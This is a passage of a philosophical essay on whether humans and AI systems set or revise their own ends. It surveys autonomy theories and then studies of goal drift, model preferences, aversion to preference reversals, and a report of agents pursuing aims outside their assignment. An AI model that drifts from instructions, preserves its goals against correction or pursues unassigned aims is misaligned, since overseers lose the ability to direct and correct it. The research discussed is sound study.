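The last objection is that having needs isn't enough to give something purposes of its own. A bacterium needs sugar as much as a mouse needs cheese, and it has evolved to swim towards it. Jaeger and his co-authors are clear that it doesn't intend to do this, isn't aware of doing it and can't reflect on it, yet they write of organisms setting their own goals. If setting a goal means adopting it by judgment or choice, the bacterium hasn't set one. It can't wonder whether sugar is worth pursuing, and in that respect it is more like the delivery robot than the carer who turned down a job in a warehouse.

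Jonas draws the line between living things and everything else, which puts people on the same side as bacteria. The original argument was about the ability to set and revise one's ends, which most living things lack. Even if Jonas is right that purposes come from need, showing that people have this ability takes something more than need.

The natural reply is that need comes first and the other abilities build on it. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer one way of dividing them up:

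- *Autonomy* is the ability to regenerate the structures that keep the system going.
- *Goal-directedness* is behaviour that tends to keep the system viable.
- *Agency* is adjusting one's dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
- *Open-endedness* is the ability to rebuild the terms on which one's future counts as going well, including one's norms.

They don't present these as stages that every system must go through in order, and a system can have some without the others. Open-endedness is the closest of the four to revising one's ends, but a species can change what counts as success for it over thousands of generations without any of its members deliberating. The list therefore helps show how much a bacterium lacks, but it doesn't show that anything able to deliberate must first have needs.

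Jonas might answer that without needs there would be nothing to deliberate about. A chess program can compare moves, but it has no reason to care which is better. This is the most persuasive part of his view, because it explains why the stamp-sorting program seemed so empty. But the bacterium is a problem for this argument too. Sugar is good for it, as rain is good for a fern, but a fern presumably doesn't mind drying out. Jonas believed that even the simplest organisms have some trace of an inner life. If he was wrong about that, a thing can have needs while nothing matters to it, and the thirsty patient's need mattered to him because he could feel his thirst. We would then want to know whether something without a metabolism could feel anything, and we couldn't settle that by showing that it doesn't need food.

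## Are human ends self-set if they come from evolution and upbringing?

If our ends grow out of needs, as Jonas thought, then they start from something evolution gave us, such as thirst, which nobody chooses to feel. Parents and teachers add a great deal more. This is a problem for the source claim, that people's ends originate in the people themselves.

### A robot with a passenger

In a 1980s essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks you to suppose that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to live that long is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for centuries, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could leave it in a fixed building with a good supply of water and sunlight, but somebody might build a road there. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule inside it and can move away from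 danger.

Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, notice danger and learn from its mistakes. Other people may have built similar robots, and yours may have to compete with them for fuel or form alliances with them. It will adopt secondary goals, some of which may take a century and turn out badly for you. Dennett even allows that another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission for a different one.

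Many philosophers would say that this robot, however clever, has only the purposes it gets from you, the sleeper. Dennett replies that they must then say the same about people, because we are related to our genes as the robot is to the sleeper. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. A gene can't see a leopard coming, but a gene that helps build an animal that can is more likely to be passed on.

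Dennett was writing mainly about whether a machine's inner states really mean anything, but he applied the comparison to purposes as well. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the idea that we are survival machines, since the biology behind it isn't controversial. That biology doesn't imply that people want what natural selection favoured. A couple who use contraception, for example, want sex without wanting to pass on their genes. Dennett accepts this, and he thinks people can learn to ignore the goal of preserving their genes and work out a highest good of their own. But if people can do that, his argument gives no reason to think the robot couldn't set aside the goal of preserving the sleeper in the same way.

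### Does evolution want anything?

The obvious objection is that you had a purpose when you built the robot, but natural selection has none. It doesn't plan or foresee anything, so our purposes can't be second-hand versions of its purposes.

Dennett answers that selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another, even though nobody has the reason in mind. Every heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but hearts became common because they pump, so a heart that thumps without pumping has failed. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) discusses a Victorian critic who was outraged by Darwin's idea that something could make a perfect machine without knowing how. Dennett also argues that a chain of purposes, each coming from an earlier one, has to begin somewhere. If it began with a mind, we would have to ask where that mind got its purposes, so he thinks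 it is better for the chain to begin with a process that has nothing in mind.

This is a good explanation of what hearts are for, but hearts don't act, so they have no ends. In one of Dennett's own examples, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It does this because it leaves more food for the cuckoo, but the chick surely has no inkling of that reason. In the same way, evolution may explain why a mother loves her baby without making the survival of her genes her end.

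If the objection is right and evolution gives us no purposes, then we really do differ from the robot, because nobody made us for their own use. But we still didn't choose the first things we cared about.

### Choosing from nothing

Someone might accept that evolution and her parents gave her her first wants, but say that she has chosen her ends for herself since then. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives an argument against this. His subject is responsibility, but the argument applies to ends too. Take a man who leaves his job at a bank to become a teacher:

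1. He has a reason for choosing to teach, which is that he values being useful more than being rich.
2. If he also chose that value for a reason, he must already have valued something else, such as being able to respect himself.
3. If he chose *that* value for a reason, he must have had a still earlier one.
4. He hasn't made infinitely many choices, so the series begins with a value he didn't choose.

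Strawson doesn't deny that people can change themselves, but he thinks that how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on what they are already like. If a random event in the man's brain had tipped him towards teaching, he would have been lucky rather than self-made. A self that stood apart from his character and made the final decision wouldn't solve the problem either, since its decision would depend on what it was like. Ruth Chang's theory of commitment raises the same question of whether anything about Maya explains why she committed herself to excitement rather than security.

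The regress is hard to fault, but we can question the standard it sets. Strawson says he means the kind of responsibility that would make it intelligible for someone to deserve eternal torment in hell. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the idea that we must create ourselves to be responsible. Alfred Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, points out that babies aren't responsible for anything, while older children seem to be responsible for some of what they do. If so, a child's first responsible action must come from a state of mind for which she wasn't responsible.

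Strawson would say that the older child isn't truly responsible either, but setting an end requires much less than the kind of responsibility that could make someone deserve hell. The banker set himself an end in the ordinary sense, because he judged that teaching was worth doing and took it up.

A defender of the distinction between people and machines must therefore choose between two meanings of "setting an end." If it means choosing an end from nothing, neither a machine nor the banker can do it. If it means adopting an end by one's own judgment, starting from values one didn't choose, then people can do it, but a machine isn't ruled out just because it also started with values it didn't choose.

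### Ann and Beth

Even if nobody chooses their first values, it may matter how they got them. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, quote Mele's story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that she would rather have a fuller life outside the office. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase the values that compete with work and give her Ann's. Beth now loves her long hours, and on reflection she approves of her new values as fully as Ann does.

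Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in their histories. On a structural theory such as Frankfurt's, only a person's present state of mind matters. Frankfurt writes that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Beth's long hours would then be as much her own choice as Ann's are hers.

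A structural theorist can explain part of our discomfort by pointing out that the dean wronged the *old* Beth. But if a stroke had changed her values overnight instead, many people would still hesitate to say that her new way of life was really hers. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes such cases, where a natural force has the same effect as a manipulator, as the typical problem for theories that blame the manipulator. The main rival theories focus on bypassing, meaning that both the dean and the stroke changed Beth's values without going through her own judgment.

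Historical theories also differ on how much history an agent needs. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the agent has come to see herself, on good evidence, as someone whom others can fairly praise or blame. Mele requires only that certain things have *not* happened. In his main case, an agent is responsible for settled values she has held for years, and somebody suddenly replaces them with radically different ones without her consent.

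Mele's reason for not requiring more is a thought experiment about Athena, a woman who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs and values. She can drop any of her values if she wants to. Mele isn't sure that Athena is possible, but he thinks that if she is, her values may be her own from the first moment, even though she has no past.

### Are programmed robots like Beth?

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a very advanced robot would resemble Beth. They are willing to suppose that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. This is a clever way to argue, because nobody can reply that the next generation of robots will have whatever is missing. Their argument is roughly this:

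1. An attitude isn't authentically an agent's own if the agent is compelled to have it and didn't arrange the compulsion.
2. A robot needs some built-in objective, such as a reward function, or it would do nothing at all, not even learn.
3. Engineers install this objective, and the robot can't get rid of it.
4. So the objective isn't the robot's own, and this undermines its responsibility for whatever it does as a result.

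*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument. It relies on an idea from Mele's earlier work, that an agent could be compelled to have attitudes that someone built into it from the beginning. The condition that Mele defends in 2025 wouldn't rule out moral responsibility for a new robot, since it has no earlier values to erase.

Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the objection that genes and upbringing program people too. They answer that the kind of cause matters, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. But they also say that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent. If so, evolution can compel us as well. A baby without any drives wouldn't learn anything, and adults can't decide to stop minding severe pain. If ends that develop from an attitude we can't get rid of aren't self-set, then human ends aren't self-set either.

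Some philosophers take the comparison further and argue that nobody is free if earlier causes determine what we do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, they argue that a manipulated agent isn't free, that an agent whose actions are determined by ordinary causes is no different in any relevant respect, and that this second agent therefore isn't free either. To maintain their distinction between robots and people, Hakli and Mäkelä have to find a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes.

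Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes two explanations of why manipulated people seem unfree, but neither shows that robots are unfree in a way humans are not. One is that manipulated people lack ultimate control over what they do, but Strawson's regress suggests that everyone lacks that. The other is that manipulation damages their capacities, but a newly built robot had no earlier capacities to damage.

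The claim that a robot can't give up its objective also needs evidence, because a trained network can keep running without its reward function. We would have to find out what goals the network had learned and whether it could give them up.

### The soldier's son and the trained model

Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier who raises his son like a tyrant. The boy takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he starts to feel uncomfortable, thinks about what he has done, gives up nearly everything he used to believe in, and ends up a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine a robot doing the same.

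Now suppose a company writes down the values it wants a language model to have and trains the model until its answers fit them. When users ask the model whether it agrees with these values, it answers that it does. Mele's condition is about responsibility for actions, but we can adapt it, along with the other theories, to ask whether each agent's values are its own.

| | Structural theory | Mele's condition | Hakli and Mäkelä's argument |
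|---|---|---|---|
| Beth after the brainwashing | Yes, if she is wholehearted | No | No |
| The son while he is a mercenary | Yes, if he is wholehearted | Nothing rules it out, since nobody replaced his settled values | Nothing rules it out if he can give them up, as he later does |
| The trained model | Yes, if it really has values and stands behind them | Nothing rules it out, unless the company replaces settled values for which the model was responsible | No, if it can't give them up |

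None of these theories separates all people from all possible machines. The structural theory looks the most favorable to the model, but it has a weakness in both the son's case and the model's. The company may have trained the model to agree with the list, just as the father may have taught his son that only cowards have doubts. If the approval came from the same training as the values, it is weak evidence that the values are the agent's own.

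The son did have one advantage over Beth, because children react to their upbringing. Mele describes a nice little boy called Mickey, who has learned from the results of behaving in different ways. Mickey has had some control over his values, although not yet enough to be responsible for them. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks that a young child's first values are just luck, so it doesn't matter how he got them. Mele disagrees. If someone gave Mickey a bully's values overnight and he was cruel to a friend the next morning, it would seem unfair to blame him.

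A model's answers also affect its training, since developers reward some and not others, but that doesn't mean it controls the training. To play a part like Mickey's, the model would at least have to learn from the results in a way that let it guide what it did next.

### Made for someone's use

The company still differs from evolution and parents in that it designs the model deliberately and for its own use. Evolution didn't make us for any purpose. Some parents do have plans for their children, like the shopkeepers who wanted their daughter to take over the shop, but most also want their children to do well for the children's own sake. The company also has more control than parents, who can't choose a child's temperament and lose most of their control when the child leaves home. The company can compare several versions of a model, discard the ones that object to their work, and retrain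 the one it keeps.

In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett argues that we need a kind of freedom he calls "social autonomy" to explain what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination, and that it also explains the more fanciful cases of manipulation. If freedom is partly social, an agent's relation to the people who shaped it could affect its freedom even when its mind works perfectly well.

But people have also shaped other people for their own use. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and raised them to be loyal soldiers. The boys were still the same kind of being as everyone else, as are other people with an oppressive upbringing. It would be more sensible to ask how far each boy could later examine the ends the sultan had given him.

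We can ask the same of a machine, and the answer may be a matter of degree. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, discusses three measures of autonomy proposed by the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within the agent rather than from an outside designer, and how far the agent can reflect on and change them. Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires the ability to arrive at one's own plan of life and revise it in light of experience.

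Design can affect how much an agent can revise its values. The soldier's son turned against his father's values because killing made him uncomfortable, a reaction his father presumably hadn't taught him. If a designer could control all of a machine's reactions and make them agree with one another, the machine might have no reason to object to any of its values, like the miser whose ends fitted together perfectly because he wanted only money. But designers rarely have that much control, as the boat that went round in circles showed. Dennett's sleeper planned for four hundred years of danger and still couldn't be sure that his robot would never meet another robot with a more persuasive idea of what to do.

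## Do present AI systems set or revise their own ends?

Dennett's robot is imaginary, but researchers have begun to observe what real systems do without a task, and whether they keep to a task they are given. A system may show an unexpected aim for several reasons. It may have judged that the aim was worth having. Its training may have given it a disposition that nobody noticed until a particular situation brought it out. Or it may have lost track of what it was doing. Only the judgment would count as setting an end, but the behaviour might look the same in every case.

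It also matters which "objective" an experiment is about, because the training objective, the reward, the user's instruction and the system's learned goal can each change while the others stay the same.

### Agents that pick their own goals

Some engineers build machines to choose goals for themselves. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed such programs and called them *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". A goal in these programs has two parts, a description of some target and a function that measures progress towards it. Imagine a robot arm at a table with some blocks:

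1. It registers where the blocks are.
2. It picks a goal, such as putting the red block on the blue one.
3. It tries, and records what happened.
4. It scores the attempt with its own measure of success. If it knocked the red block off the table, it can also count the attempt as practice at knocking blocks off tables.
5. It uses the scores to improve its movements. It may also update how it describes, scores and picks goals. Then it starts again.

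Nobody hands the arm a reward during this loop, but it needs some way of picking a goal at step 2. If it picked at random, it would waste time on goals it had already mastered or could never reach. Goals of middling difficulty are a better choice, but a goal that depends on luck, such as making a coin land heads, stays middling for ever. Many designers therefore use learning progress, which is the change in the arm's success rate. In one version that Colas and colleagues describe, the program favours goals at which it is improving but still often fails:

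value of a goal = (1 − success rate) × learning progress

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Learning progress | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Toss a coin and get heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arm practises stacking until it can do it reliably. The value of stacking then falls towards zero, and the arm moves on to something else. Designers often count a decline in skill as progress too, so that the arm goes back to a skill it has begun to lose.

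In most of the programs in the survey, engineers defined the range of possible goals and how to score them. A few programs learn their own scoring. One of the programs, IMAGINE, has goals written as phrases, such as "grow any blue object", and can recombine words to make goals it has not encountered before. But the designers still chose learning progress, or a similar signal, for the program to maximize, and the program has no way to revise that choice.

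The arm resembles Schmidtz's teenager Kate, except that Kate keeps performing operations after she has stopped looking for a career, whereas the arm drops stacking as soon as it stops producing progress, so each of the arm's goals looks like a means. The arm isn't unusual in having a signal it didn't choose, since evolution presumably gave children their curiosity. But a child may come to love the piano and still play it forty years after she stops improving.

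Whether a program counts as autotelic can depend on where we draw its boundaries. Agent57, a game-playing program, chooses before each attempt how to weigh outside rewards against its own curiosity. Its developers didn't describe this as choosing a goal, and they treated the choosing mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if we count the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 sets its own goals. The formula for reward raised the same problem, because the reward was outside the system only by convention.

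Language models have made step 2 much freer, since they can write a goal in words. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that takes in a user's comments but sets its own tasks. Its design or standing instructions always constrain its goals, though the instructions may be as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a program that starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It chooses its own jobs from built-in routines for maintenance and self-improvement, and its policy forbids it to publish anything, pay anyone or make destructive changes.

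A program that chooses how to carry out an assigned task has much the same freedom as a night porter deciding which corridor to check first. The hotel decides what the porter is there to do, but he also has ends of his own outside work, such as looking after his family and tending his allotment. To find out whether a program has anything comparable, we would have to see what it does without an assigned task.

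### "Do what you want"

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment that gave language models a memory and a way to keep running, but no task. The models settled into one of three patterns: they built a project, investigated themselves methodically, or philosophised.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, got less striking results. They gave ten models access to the files of four fictional public services, such as a hospital planning its wards and a city dividing up a budget. The files contained problems that needed attention, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. Nothing changed unless the model changed it, so its actions could not be responses to a new email. Some runs began with the words "Do what you want" and others with "You have no assigned task."

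The models opened the records in 96.9 per cent of these open-ended runs, but they produced something or gave themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. In 80.3 per cent they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time, although they could have stopped at any point. Much of what they did was reread files. When the experimenters asked for a short summary instead, the models produced something in 86 per cent of runs.

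Training explains much of this. Developers train such models to carry out requests, and in about a third of the open-ended runs the model wrote that it needed an instruction. In a nearly empty workspace, the same models wrote this in only 1.2 per cent of runs, perhaps because the other runs were set in an office, where people expect to be given orders. The opposite result would also have been hard to interpret, because a model that starts a project after reading "Do what you want" may just be following an instruction.

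Behaviour also varied more between models than between prompts. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything. Apertus-8B produced something in 90 per cent of its open-ended runs, but most of its files were boilerplate. In a typical run, Llama-3.1-8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders and created four empty ones. None of the ten models was among the strongest of 2026. When Kozachek and Srivastava later told a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look at the files and "see what needs doing", it worked on at least one of the problems in 87 per cent of runs, though in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. This suggests that the idleness is specific to particular models, although Sonnet was following a vague instruction rather than setting its own end.

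A game with a menu of goals makes it easier to compare models with people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which the player is an apprentice alchemist who picks one of six potions and then guesses which ingredients to add, and in what order. Some potions take two ingredients and others four. After 144 rounds of free choice, the player takes a surprise test on every recipe. The 175 people who played got no extra pay for learning the recipes.

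People worked through the potions, getting the recipe right in 40 per cent of the free rounds and 64 per cent of the test questions on those potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people in the free rounds, but their scores fell sharply in the test because they tended to find an easy recipe and keep making it. Several models tended to choose whichever potion was listed first, though a potion's place in the list is not a reason to want it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more like the human players in that it repeated goals about as often as they did, and it learned nearly all the recipes.

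The people seem to have wanted to know the recipes, which the game didn't require, while GPT-5 settled for a run of successes. But both people and models chose from six goals that someone else had written, and the people's choices don't show that they made potion-brewing one of their own ends. One model also came close to the human pattern on several measures, so the results are little evidence of what machines in general can't do. Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its drop in the test was somewhat smaller when they had it reason before choosing.

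### Do models prefer anything?

A model that does nothing with its freedom might still care how things turn out. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by making 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and more than once, because the answers varied. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the answers. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

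Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the function that turns distances on a bell curve into probabilities. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the kayak about 76 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better a utility function predicted its choices. One test of coherence is how often a model's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a parrot, the parrot to a bicycle and the bicycle to the kayak. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible results, and valued some situations for what they were likely to lead to. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility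 option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues kept the descriptions of the outcomes fixed and tested their function on answers they hadn't used to build it, so the function could have failed the test. Their result is therefore better evidence than a function fitted to the choices of the man who rolls dice.

Yet preferences can be coherent without being anyone's considered judgment. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably nobody at OpenAI chose that ratio, just as the boat's designers didn't choose the circling, and there is no sign that GPT-4o had a reason for it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar preferences, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

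*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) criticises their method because it relies on what models say they prefer, which may differ from what they actually choose, and because it asks about choices few models will ever face, such as one about a kayak. (This is Sam Wang, not the Wang who proposed the jury of reward functions.) Wang and colleagues had twenty models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The options included converting 10 or 20 temperatures, and writing 10 or 20 crossword clues. Models chose the shorter task more often when the work was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

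In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They most often chose questions designed to draw out the kind of text models write when they can write anything. They avoided obscene questions and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Typically, a model would choose a question of its most popular kind over one of its least popular kind 97 per cent of the time. Several models also strongly favoured options in a certain position, an effect Wang and colleagues removed statistically.

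Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so a dislike of it is surprising. But these models first learn to predict human writing, which contains many complaints about dull jobs, and the dislike could come from there without any developer intending it. Wang and colleagues say that research into the causes has barely begun. By a preference they mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which a model can have whether or not it ever judged that tedium was worth avoiding.

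Other experiments suggest that the preferences aren't very stable. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models a choice of investments. All were averse to risk, some more than others, and they turned down options that were plainly worse. But their preferences shifted with the wording of the experiment, and they violated the rule that the relative appeal of two options shouldn't depend on a third. The customer who switched to steak when he heard about the frog's legs would break a similar rule, and he had a good reason. So a violation doesn't prove that a model is confused unless we also know whether the new wording told it anything relevant. Buchanan and Foster also found that further training could give a model whatever attitude to risk its owner wanted, which suggests that the attitude is an adjustable product of training.

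*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence that these preferences guide what a model does, rather than only describing it afterwards. The experimenters found a pattern of activity inside two models that predicted which of two tasks each would choose. Altering that activity while a model was reading about a task strongly affected which task the model then completed. To that extent the models differ from the dinner guest, whose utility numbers only described her choices.

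Harmful tasks normally scored lower than harmless ones on the same pattern, but the order flipped when the model was playing an evil character. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't come to want people dead, because he has wants of his own apart from the role. Perhaps a model also has wants of its own, and its usual helpful character is closer to them. Or the helpful character may be another role, which the model plays most often because developers trained it to. The experiment shows that a model's evaluations depend heavily on context, but not which of them, if any, are the model's own.

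### Losing hold of a goal

Other studies test whether a model keeps a goal it has been given. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), a model manages an investment fund in a simulation. Its standing instructions are, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives news of rivals making more money and emails from unhappy clients, but no order to change its goal. If the model would normally put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission shares and now puts in only 60 per cent, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

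All four models drifted in some conditions, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.9 for drift when its instructions were simply to pursue profit and the pressure favoured low emissions. Drift under this kind of pressure nearly disappeared when the instructions described profit as its "one and only goal". Pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, the qualities that developers train into these models. A model can therefore abandon an instructed goal because its learned dispositions have stayed the same.

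A second experiment by Arike and colleagues, which resembles the carer's story, tested whether a means would turn into an end. The model had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal, cutting emissions, and return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. After pursuing profit for long enough, most of the models failed to switch back fully. They were more likely to keep their old shares than to buy more of the wrong kind. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet held almost perfectly to its goal after 64.

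To find out why the models drifted from their goal, Arike and colleagues changed the record of the profit-seeking phase. When they replaced the whole phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one fragment of text, the models drifted much less. They also tried replacing everything the model had said and done with meaningless strings, and the longer this went on, the worse the models then kept to their goal. This suggests the models were continuing whatever pattern they found in their own record, though the statistics were too weak to settle it. If so, GPT-4o mini kept its profitable shares out of something like habit, rather than because it had come to value profit. The carer, by contrast, came to value her patients and could say what she saw in them, and a long stretch of meaningless text would not have had the same effect on her.

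Newer models keep to their goals more reliably, but they can still inherit another model's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test under pressure, and every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds with almost no deviation. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Several continued in the wrong direction, and some appeared to identify the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

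Menon and colleagues also switched the instructions halfway through, from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The researchers can't say whether these models chose to ignore the new goal or never noticed it, so the behavior may not be goal preservation, even if it looks like it. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually made the switch. In that case, more reasoning made the model more willing to adopt a new instruction, though its willingness to follow new instructions might itself have been fixed by training.

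### Changing one's mind for a reason

Another of Menon and colleagues' simulations shows a limitation of drift scores. A model orders the queue in an emergency department, with instructions to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients who wait have a 20 per cent chance of dying in each round. The drift score is the number of pairs in which an uninsured patient is ahead of an insured one, divided by the largest number of such pairs the queue could contain. With two insured and two uninsured patients, the maximum is four, so a queue with two such pairs scores 2/4, or 0.5.

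A decent nurse would score badly on this test, because she would see people dying and decide that insurance was a poor reason to treat somebody first. A confused model could get the same score. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to vary the reason for breaking the rule. If the model drops the insurance rule when uninsured patients are dying but follows it when they only have sprained ankles, the change depends on the deaths. Even then, the model might be falling back on a concern for life that it acquired in training. That would not disqualify it, since the nurse presumably acquired hers from her upbringing, but the model would have dropped an instruction and kept its deeper goal.

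Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, asks for something closer to the revision claim. He argues that a person must be able to take an objective view of her own values and how she came by them, and to change herself as a result. As some evidence for parts of this in language models, he cites an experiment in which models trained to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-takers, although their training data contained no such description. But noticing a tendency is different from judging it, as Korsgaard's tired carer did. Ward knew of no test of whether AI systems could reflect on their goals and change them. He also left open whether reasoning during a single conversation might be enough, or whether the model might have to keep learning afterwards for the change to last.

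Mazeika and colleagues did ask models about futures in which the model had come to prefer the outcome it now ranked lower. Larger models were more averse to such futures when the reversal was large. This seems to fit the argument that agents protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show models resisting any actual change. The descriptions also gave no reason for the reversal. In that respect they were like the pill that would have made a father care only about model railways, which he could refuse and still be open to argument.

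### What developers say

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2026, describing the character and values it hopes they will have. It would like Claude to regard these values as its own, and observes that everyone's character comes from somewhere. That shows at most that training, like a child's upbringing, doesn't prevent values from being one's own. Anthropic accepts that Claude's agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right, because training on it helped produce the agreement. The company says it wants to know where Claude disagrees, but it also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or retrain it. Claude may argue for a revision to the constitution, but Anthropic decides whether to make one.

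In "Research acceleration", a statement from September 2026, OpenAI announced a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, and added that "people still set our research priorities". This fits Chai and Railton's remark that humans mostly specify the goals for now. However, what OpenAI lets the system decide is weak evidence about what the system could decide.

However, people do not fully control what a system pursues. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had pursued an aim outside their assignment. But a system can pursue an aim that nobody assigned without having set that aim itself, as the boat that went round in circles did.

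None of the experiments tested whether a system, given a reason to change its ultimate ends, would change them for that reason. The table lists what the experiments do provide evidence about.

| Finding | "Objective" studied | Bears on | Leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autotelic programs pick goals at which they are improving, in the survey by Colas and colleagues | Goals the program picks, under a signal its designers fixed | Context, and part of source | Whether a program could come to value a goal after progress stops |
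| Most models left without a task read files and wrote nothing, according to Kozachek and Srivastava | Learned goal | Source | Whether they lacked aims or were waiting for orders, and whether stronger models would do the same |
| Most models chose potions less like people than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, according to Molinaro and colleagues | Goals chosen from a menu | Source | Whether any player, human or machine, made a potion its own end |
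| Larger models state more coherent preferences and dislike big reversals of them, according to Mazeika and colleagues | Learned goal | Source and revision | Whether the models have reasons for their preferences, and whether a good argument would change them |
| Models avoid tedious tasks even when they must do what they choose, according to Wang and colleagues | Learned goal | Source | Which part of training the preference came from |
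| Preferences shift with the wording, and training can reset them, according to Buchanan and Foster | Learned goal | Context and source | Whether the shifts respond to anything relevant |
| An internal score affects task choice and flips with the character, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* | Learned goal | Context | Which character's preferences, if any, are the model's own |
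| Models drift from assigned goals or inherit another model's drift, according to Arike and colleagues and Menon and colleagues | Instruction | Revision | Whether a departure from the instruction was a mistake, a habit or a judgment |
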